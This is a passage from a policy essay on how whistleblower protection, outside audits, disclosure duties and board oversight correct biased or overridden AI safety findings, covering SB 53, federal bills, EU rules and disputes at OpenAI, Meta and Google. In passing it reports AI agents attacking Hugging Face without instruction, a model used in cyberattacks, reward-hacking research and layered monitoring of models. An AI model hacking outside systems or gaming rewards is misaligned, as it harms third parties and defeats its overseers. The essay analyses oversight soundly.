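Many employees lost their cases because officials read the law narrowly, and Moberly also found that investigators misapplied the burden of proof. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites a complaint by two senators that narrow readings had led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of those employees worked for private subsidiaries of public companies. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

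The record of Sarbanes-Oxley is a bad sign for SB 53. Sarbanes-Oxley had the same favourable burden of proof, but this did little for employees whose cases failed because the law didn't cover them or what they reported. Companies have plenty of room to dispute the meaning of "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" before a court considers why they fired someone. California's courts may read these terms more generously than federal officials read Sarbanes-Oxley, since SB 53 requires them to interpret it liberally.

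Anthropic's employees gained Sarbanes-Oxley protection for reporting shareholder fraud when the company went public in November 2026. Reporting a safety claim that misleads investors might qualify, and the employee wouldn't need to show that anyone could die.

Internal reporting seems more promising, although the evidence is indirect. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied well over a million reports made through a large hotline provider at roughly a thousand US public companies. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. This may be because managers learned of problems early enough to fix them, but well-run companies may also get more reports because their staff trust them.

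On either explanation, an empty quarterly summary of anonymous reports should not reassure a board, because employees may have nothing to report or may not trust the channel. The study also can't show that internal reporting works when the managers who receive a warning have already decided to override it. In that case, the channel is useful mainly because SB 53 requires the company to pass the report on to its directors.

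### The proposed federal law

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced in May with senators from both parties, would remove several of SB 53's limits. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size. They could report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger". The danger would not have to involve a minimum number of deaths. They could report to members of Congress, who may or may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53.

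An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. The remedies would include reinstatement and twice the lost pay, with interest. If a company fired someone earning $300,000 a year and the case took two years, the back pay would be $1.2 million before interest. Companies could not use an employment contract to force the dispute into private arbitration.

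The bill would protect Tom, and Maya would no longer need to predict more than 50 deaths to be protected. Lena would be protected if she went to a member of Congress, but still not if she went to a journalist.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but worry about the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and the company could call almost any response appropriate. The phrase suits overrides fairly well, because the employee's complaint is that managers knew of a danger and went ahead. It works less well for an employee who finds a new danger and wants to tell the government before managers have had time to respond.

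The bill would also not protect some embedded evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, and METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, so their staff would not be covered if the company they assessed retaliated. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws, because otherwise a breach of SB 53 would not by itself be enough to protect the person who reported it.

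The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have endorsed it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, includes its own version of the protections. None of these protections is known to have become law by early December 2026.

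### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies the general whistleblower directive of 2019 to reports of violations of the act. This protection took effect on August 2, 2026. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, had already opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

The directive protects a much wider group than SB 53. It covers employees, former employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks California's lack of protection for relatives is a weakness, because in many San Francisco area couples, both partners work in AI.

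The directive can also protect someone who goes public if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, generally within three months. The same applies if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, or that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or have little chance of success. If Lena worked in Paris and an official had ignored her report for three months, she could probably tell a journalist and still be protected.

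EU law protects whistleblowers only if they report a suspected breach of the rules, so reporting a danger alone is not enough. In practice, this may be less of a limit than in California, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model despite a serious, unaddressed danger could therefore be a breach.

Most frontier developers' safety staff work in the United States. Someone in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but EU law would probably not stop the company from firing them. The AI Office isn't on SB 53's list of recipients either.

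### Reports and claims so far

No whistleblower report or retaliation claim under SB 53 is publicly known as of early December 2026. Employees may have used the law without the public knowing, because the public records exemption covers their reports and companies can settle disputes privately. From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information about the whistleblower reports the office has reviewed.

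In the closest public case, Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company and its parent SpaceX in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports Kim's claim that a co-founder of xAI rejected his proposals for safety measures and fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to the leadership on AI safety. The companies did not immediately comment. The firing happened more than three months before SB 53 took effect, too early for the law to cover it.

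Kim's complaint alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", including helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. That wording fits a law that protects reports of illegality, but xAI can respond that he was warning about what might happen, not reporting a violation. A covered employee who raised the same concern with the right person today could claim protection for reporting the danger itself, if it was specific and large enough.

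## Cases that need both kinds of remedy

An outside evaluator learns little from staff who are afraid to talk, and an employee's warning has little influence if nobody outside the company can check it. In several disputes, a remedy for biased findings has depended on a remedy for overridden ones, or the reverse. In others, it isn't clear whether the company's findings were biased or overridden.

### Employees who inform outside evaluators

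Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a program manager. METR had published its report in late August.

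In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three researchers of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). They replied with an open letter on October 8. The next day OpenAI wrote of a "significant breach of trust" and said it does not fire people for raising concerns, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that a spokesperson also described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

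The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says he was told, only verbally, that his was the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who worked on monitorability (keeping a model's reasoning legible enough for people to catch misbehaviour), says he was told he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. All three deny leaking concerns about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra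 model to The Information, a news site.

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or which policies they broke, and no outside body is known to have reviewed the evidence. The timing looks bad for the company because, as Koch points out, the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits developers to working with an outside evaluator. But Koch isn't neutral, since his organization supports AI whistleblowers. A company about to admit evaluators might also have honest reasons to enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly. The Decoder reported that in 2024 OpenAI fired two other safety researchers over alleged leaks, which could mean either that it habitually punishes critics or that it has a consistently strict policy on leaks.

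External access worked in this case, at least up to a point, since METR did its audit and published a report. But such access depends on the willingness of the company's own employees to talk. Suppose three people know that a test was badly flawed, and each has a 50% chance of telling a visiting evaluator, independently of the others. The evaluator hears about the flaw 87.5% of the time. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 10%, the figure falls to about 27%, even though the evaluator's contract and computer access have not changed.

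Whistleblower law would be the natural remedy for this, but SB 53 protects only reports to certain recipients, which don't include METR. An employee in Korbak's position is protected mainly by the company's own instructions to talk to the evaluator, which the company can later say he exceeded. The public accounts mention contact with evaluators, executives and board members, but no report to a government agency. Balesni's contact with executives might have counted as internal reporting under SB 53, but only if he was warning of a catastrophic danger or a legal violation.

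If OpenAI's account is right, better protection would not and should not have saved these jobs, because a company has to be able to discipline someone who gives an evaluator material the evaluator does not need to see. If the researchers' account is right, the law has a serious gap. A written agreement on what staff may tell an evaluator, with legal protection for anything they say within it, could close that gap without protecting every leak. The evaluator could also have the right to hear why a company removed its contact, and to publish the fact.

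The letter warned that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. OpenAI kept METR as one of the four assessors it announced in November. The concern about access is harder to dismiss because NPR described limits on the new programme, though nobody has shown that the firings had anything to do with them. OpenAI's protocols for the assessors cover employee discussions, but staff will probably pay more attention to what happens to the next colleague who has an awkward conversation with an assessor.

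The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee's published powers don't include reviewing dismissals. Letting it review dismissals of safety staff would arguably be reasonable, since it relies on evaluators and so has an interest in whether employees feel able to talk to them.

### Research that the public never saw

Outsiders knew that an investigation was under way in the OpenAI dispute, but most people had never heard of the study at issue in lawsuits against Meta. Jeff Horwitz (2025) described the study for Reuters in *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, based on a filing by US school districts that are suing the company.

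In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to the filing, those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project without pursuing or publishing the result, and attributed the negative finding to the "existing media narrative" about the company. According to the filing, staff privately told a senior executive that the result was valid. One employee compared staying silent about it to how tobacco companies acted when they knew cigarettes were harmful.

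Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. He argued that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they quit, which would not show that using it had made them feel worse. He also accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotations and said Meta had spent more than a decade listening to parents and making changes to protect teenagers.

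Meta's objection to the method is fair, because participants know whether they have given up Facebook and their expectations can affect their answers. But a company that thinks a study is flawed can publish it and explain the flaw, or run a better one. Meta's reason would also be easier to accept if the company had held favourable results to the same standard, and its lenient statistical threshold for research on the benefits of its platform suggests that it did not always do this.

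Replication was possible without Meta's help, and outsiders had already done a similar experiment. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. So the public had evidence of the kind that Meta allegedly withheld. But these participants also knew that they had left Facebook, so repeating the design would not settle Stone's objection.

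No replication could have revealed that Meta had such a result itself and decided to stop. That fact matters for judging the company's later decisions, and perhaps for its legal liability. It came out because plaintiffs in a lawsuit can demand internal documents. But litigation is slow. About five years passed between the study and the news reports, and people kept using Facebook in the meantime.

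An employee could have revealed the study much sooner, but California's general whistleblower law might not have protected them, because it isn't obvious that shelving a study on well-being is illegal. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers would not cover a similar study of a chatbot's effect on loneliness either. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called their claims nonsense and said its virtual-reality division had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, since the start of 2022. As with OpenAI's economic research, the number of studies doesn't show which results the company let people see.

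A public register of planned studies would have been a more direct remedy. It would have listed Project Mercury as a study that had started but had no published results, and anyone could have asked why. But publishing the results would not have obliged Meta to change anything. The school districts also allege that Meta made a decision to hold back safety features because it feared they would reduce growth. If both allegations are true, Meta needed one remedy to get the research published and another to get its managers to act on it.

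AI companies have faced similar accusations about research on risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign away his right to criticise the company, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish such work. He said the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

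### Google's chip-design paper

Google's dispute over chip design is one of the best-documented cases in which an employee challenged a company's finding internally and academics then tried to replicate it, though the finding was not about safety. It is still unclear who was right.

In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues trained an AI system by trial and error to arrange the large components of a computer chip. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power use, performance and area, and that Google had used it to design one of its own AI chips.

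Satrajit Chatterjee, another Google researcher, led a team that re-examined the claim. Their draft, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, argued that a well-implemented version of simulated annealing, an optimisation method from the 1980s, did better. Google declined to let them publish the draft and fired Chatterjee in March 2022. Daisuke Wakabayashi and Cade Metz (2022) reported both sides in the New York Times article *Another Firing Among Google's A.I. Brain Trust, and More Discord*. Google said it had vetted the Nature paper thoroughly, the critique did not meet its standards, and it had dismissed Chatterjee with cause. Goldie said Chatterjee had waged a two-year campaign of misinformation against her and Mirhoseini. Chatterjee sued, alleging that Google fired him for objecting that it was misleading people about the technology.

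*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), by Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, is the most thorough outside attempt at replication. Google had released much of its code, but the team had to reconstruct some missing parts. In their tests, Google's method generally did worse than simulated annealing and commercial software. Kahng later retracted a commentary in Nature in which he had praised the original paper.

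Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had not really run their method. They said the team had skipped pretraining, in which the system practises on other chips first. They also said it had used a twentieth as many experience-gathering processes and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on outdated chip designs. Another critic, Igor Markov, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the missing pretraining could not explain the gap. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing chip-design software, so commercial interest could have influenced both sides.

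Nature attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum. In the addendum, the Google team gave more detail about the method and reported that the company had used it in three more generations of its chips. Google also released a pretrained version of the system. Nature did not retract the paper, and Markov and the Google team still disagreed when they set out their cases in November 2024.

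Google's continued use of the method is evidence that it works, because the company would lose money by making worse chips. It is much weaker evidence that the method beats the best alternative, which was the point in dispute. The replication is also hard to interpret because, as Google points out, a small team ran it with less computing power and no pretraining. Its poor result could mean either that the original claim was wrong or that the team didn't do enough to reproduce it.

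With better access, a neutral team could have tested which of these explanations was right. It could have run Google's full system on Google's own chip designs, and let the critics tune simulated annealing on the same designs with the same computing budget. The designs are trade secrets, so the team would have had to work inside the company, much as METR does at Anthropic. A journal can ask for such a test, but it can't force a company to allow it.

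Chatterjee's dismissal shows that whistleblower law fits scientific disagreements poorly. Overrating your own algorithm is not illegal, so an employee who wants the protection of California's general law has to present the complaint as one about fraud or some other offence. This makes the dispute more hostile, and a court then has to decide whether the employee had reason to suspect wrongdoing, although the original disagreement was about whose baseline was better. A company could instead promise to let internal critics publish, with a reply from the original team alongside. If Google had done this in 2022, readers would have had both sets of results two years before the addendum, and Google could still have argued that the critique was bad.

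### Claims that exaggerate danger

Google's critics accused the company of overstating a benefit, but companies can also overstate a danger, to make their products seem powerful or to encourage regulation that hurts smaller rivals. David Sacks accused Anthropic of this, and other critics have made the same accusation about particular research. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded that people who wanted regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies". Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical details that would let others confirm the attack or defend against it.

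Anthropic's general warning has held up well. According to the California Attorney General, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026 without being told to. But a company whose general warning is correct can still exaggerate a particular case, and outsiders can't tell whether it has without seeing the evidence.

Replication is well suited to this problem. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. That August, two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI had presented its first decision as an experiment in caution, so it would be unfair to call it dishonest. But the students showed that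 withholding such a model could not keep it out of circulation for long. Golechha and colleagues' partial replication of Anthropic's work on reward hacking likewise made an alarming result look less general.

In a complaint against OpenAI, the attorney general objects that reporting on the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was a foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. Such a description can overstate how uncontrollable AI is while understating how careless the company was. To correct it, an outsider would need access to the company's records or a witness, because replicating the models' behaviour would not show what the company knew about its test environment beforehand.

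Suspicion of exaggeration also hurts people who give honest warnings. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in 2024 partly because warnings about AI's dangers are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". He also said that OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish. An outside evaluator can make an alarming result believable by confirming it, so companies that sincerely worry about a risk have their own reason to want independent checks.

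The earlier numerical example gives a rough estimate of the harm from exaggeration. With honest testing, the expected loss was 2.8 per model. Suppose the team also raises an alarm on half of the 740 models that the test did not flag, chosen at random. The company then withholds 360 more safe models and 10 more dangerous ones, and the loss rises to 5.4. When the team suppressed half of its flags, the loss was 11.4. Suppression is worse here because the loss from releasing a dangerous model is ten times the loss from withholding a safe one. The calculation leaves out the longer-term damage if people stop believing alarms, which could be considerable.

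This difference in harm is a decent reason for whistleblower laws to concentrate on concealed danger, but that focus leaves little protection for an employee who thinks the company is exaggerating and so has no "specific and substantial danger" to report. SB 53 offers one narrow route. It protects employees who report a breach of its ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban is not limited to statements that understate the risk. But the ban's good-faith exemption would probably cover many exaggerations, and a vague forecast that AI might soon become very dangerous would be nearly impossible to prove misleading. Employees of a listed company might do better to report that it had misled investors about what its models can do.

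### Which remedies reach which faults

In the table, "direct" means a remedy can correct the fault by itself if it works as intended. "Partial" means the remedy helps only in some cases or needs something else, such as publicity or someone willing to act.

| Fault | Replication | Outside access | Board that can stop a release | Disclosure duty | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
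| A company understates a danger | Direct | Direct | None | Partial | Partial |
| A company keeps a sound result from the public | Partial | Partial | Partial | Direct | Partial |
| Nobody tests for a danger | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| A company exaggerates a danger | Direct | Direct | None | Partial | Partial |
| Managers override a sound finding | Partial | Partial | Direct | Partial | Partial |
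| Staff are afraid to inform evaluators | Partial | None | Partial | None | Direct |

If each fault had only its own remedies, replication and access would directly affect faults in findings and have no effect on overrides, and the reverse would be true of the other three remedies. The first and fourth rows come closest to this pattern, but they depart from it because published methods let outsiders find errors and an employee can reveal that a company changed a result. Whistleblower protection is much weaker in the fourth row than in the first, for the reasons above.

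When a company keeps a sound result secret, the public evidence is faulty, yet the direct remedy is disclosure. Disclosure works only if the duty to disclose covers the study and outsiders can tell that the study exists. Medicine's trial register lets outsiders see which studies exist, but SB 53 does not. Replication can reproduce the result without showing that the company knew it. Giving an evaluator access to company documents helps if the evaluator finds the right one and the company doesn't redact it. A whistleblower's report may go no further than the official who receives it, and a board can order publication only if it wants to.

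The row on overrides differs less obviously from the simple match. Disclosure and whistleblower protection are meant as remedies for decisions, but they work only by informing other people, who must then have the power and the wish to act. Only the board can stop the release directly. Replication and outside access are marked "partial" because they help mainly when the result becomes public.

If nobody tests for a danger, there is no result to replicate. A board, or an evaluator who sets the scope of testing, can add the missing test, and readers of a published framework can at least notice that it omits the danger. An employee can report a suspicion but may find it hard to show reasonable cause without a test result.

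In the last row, access can't solve the problem because people are afraid to use it. Replication partly avoids the problem because it needs no help from staff, and a board can investigate a suspicious dismissal if it has the authority. Whistleblower protection is marked "direct", but this is correct only if the law covers what staff tell an evaluator. California's law doesn't, so for OpenAI's remaining safety staff the entry is closer to "none".

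## Which remedies current law and policy emphasize

Binding US law may rely on disclosure and whistleblower protection and leave outside checks on safety findings mostly voluntary. If so, the law is better at exposing a company that breaks its own rule than one that follows the rule but uses a weak test.

### Coding the main instruments

The table codes nine laws, bills and agreements. A law is binding once enacted, and a voluntary instrument is one that a company can decline to join. The other entries follow these rules:

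- "Yes" means that the instrument requires the remedy, would require it if passed, or commits its signatories to it.
- "Partly" means that it covers only some cases, or gives a regulator a power that the regulator may not use.
- "No" means that it leaves the remedy out.
- "Not mentioned" means that descriptions by sponsors, analysts or journalists do not mention the remedy, which is weaker evidence than a "no".

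Outside testing includes replication and audits, and counts only if people the company does not employ must do it. A duty to disclose whether outsiders tested a model does not count. Access means outsiders can see non-public models or records. The board column shows whether directors must oversee safety or receive reports about it.

| Instrument | Force | Outside testing | Access | Board | Disclosure | Staff protection |
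|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Binding | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Binding from January 2027 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Binding | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, mainly to regulators | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly to regulators | Yes |
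| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version) | Proposed | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |

### The three state laws

California's SB 53 fits the hypothesis well. It imposes disclosure duties and protects some staff, but it does not require companies to use an outside evaluator.

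New York fits the pattern less well. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act requires no outside audit, but it also has no whistleblower section. Employees in New York rely instead on the state's general labour law, which protects those who report a serious public danger even if the company has broken no law. That law also covers many independent contractors, so Tom, the contractor in the earlier example, would probably be better protected there than in California.

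The Illinois law is the hardest of the three state laws to classify. AEI describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and its key points mention neither audits nor staff. But the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act named these laws as targets of a clause that would have stopped states from imposing new duties in several areas, including third-party audits. One of the three may already require audits, or the sponsors may only have wanted to prevent future requirements. If Illinois does require them, it is an important exception to the hypothesis.

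Disclosure is the only remedy that all three states clearly require. Of the three, only California is known to have added whistleblower rules written for AI, so the hypothesis somewhat overstates how much US law relies on such rules. The hypothesis is correct that neither California nor New York requires outside verification.

Boards get even less attention. SB 53 requires large developers to share anonymous staff reports with their directors, but it doesn't give directors a veto over releases. OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general include such a power, but they apply only to OpenAI.

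Newer state bills include both kinds of remedy. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), as introduced, paired transparency with whistleblower protection, much as California had. California's proposed Assure Act would instead put third-party safety auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development.

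### The White House accord

The federal government has so far asked companies for promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. That day, the vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

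The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
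3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The accord includes an outside audit and board oversight but, as described, does not cover publishing results or protecting staff, which is almost the reverse of SB 53. A company that did everything in both would be using most of the available remedies, but nobody could force it to follow the accord.

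The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 the government's AI task force and the companies set official deadlines, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The table follows the list in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

| Layer | By December 31, 2026 | By January 31, 2027 |
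|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | No further date |
| Outside auditor | Hire an auditor | No further date |
| Board committee | No date | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could sign a contract on December 31, release three more models in the spring and receive its first audit in the summer. The board deadline is even less firm, since the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with outside evaluators, so hiring an auditor may require little new from them.

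The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for missing a date. Its promises are so vague that they would be hard to use in court, though the text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

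The accord doesn't say who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. A firm could help design a company's safety controls and then audit them, or accept a scope so narrow that it misses the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of the assessors' own work. She has a conflict of interest, because her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favour accredited firms. But the gap is real. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written their own standards for evaluators' independence, and the accord would not stop another signatory from adopting weaker ones.

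The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from the internal team and the auditor, may be the most valuable if companies take it seriously. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, such a committee might have acted on the warnings. The accord makes the committee responsible for getting problems fixed, but as described, it doesn't specify whether the committee can stop a release.

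### The European Union

The EU departs from the American pattern by letting a regulator check a company's findings itself. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act may therefore cover some Claude models that SB 53 misses. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European AI Office. The office can demand access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model if necessary.

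The penalties are also much larger. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation.

Developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, alongside the company's own tests. Signing is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, which doesn't itself require every company to hire an outside evaluator. Signatories can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A company that would prefer no evaluator has little reason to search hard, so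 the value of this commitment depends on whether the AI Office questions claims that none could be found.

The code also covers remedies that the White House accord leaves out. Signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and must not retaliate against workers who report concerns about systemic risk to the authorities. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, for instance to a board or one of its committees.

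The code is voluntary but has more force than the accord. The AI Office uses it to judge whether signatories are meeting their legal duties, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these commitments, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Much of what the companies report goes only to the AI Office, so the public may see little of what European regulators learn.

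### The three federal proposals

Three proposals before the US Congress would require outside checks. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a company needs permission to release one.

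Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on private, government-licensed "independent verification organizations." The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two checks in the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Large developers would have undergone a yearly compliance audit, which could have revealed an override. The very largest would also have had to retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would have had access to unredacted records at any time, so it might also have caught a weak test.

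A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could have suspended the model. Evaluators such as METR have no such route now. The July version also set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

One weakness of the July version was that each developer would have hired its own verifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat hired their own auditors before the reform. Licensing and a yearly federal report on verifiers' independence would have reduced this problem but not removed it. Another weakness was that the bill let the regulator raise its threshold of 10^26 operations but did not mention lowering it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computing than that, so the regulator may need to lower the threshold.

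The July version had no section protecting staff. The June draft before it, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), had included outside audits and whistleblower protection. It might also have overridden the three state laws, according to *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (DLA Piper, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

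Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and it relies on independent verifiers. Such a licence is a strong remedy for overrides, because managers who wanted to ignore a finding would also have to persuade a regulator. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. This suggests that the government already has some informal influence over releases, so outside checks in the United States may not be entirely voluntary.

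The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards. A public evaluator doesn't need a contract from the company it assesses, which avoids much of the problem with Trahan's verifiers. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which could reduce the motive for overrides.

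According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. Most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

All three proposals therefore differ from the states' approach by requiring outside checks, but none is known to protect the staff those checks depend on. Congress is considering such protection separately, in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

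### Why outside checks remain mostly voluntary

California has twice considered and rejected compulsory audits. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by the senator who later wrote SB 53, would have required developers of the largest models to undergo yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it lacked an empirical basis and singled out large models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement.

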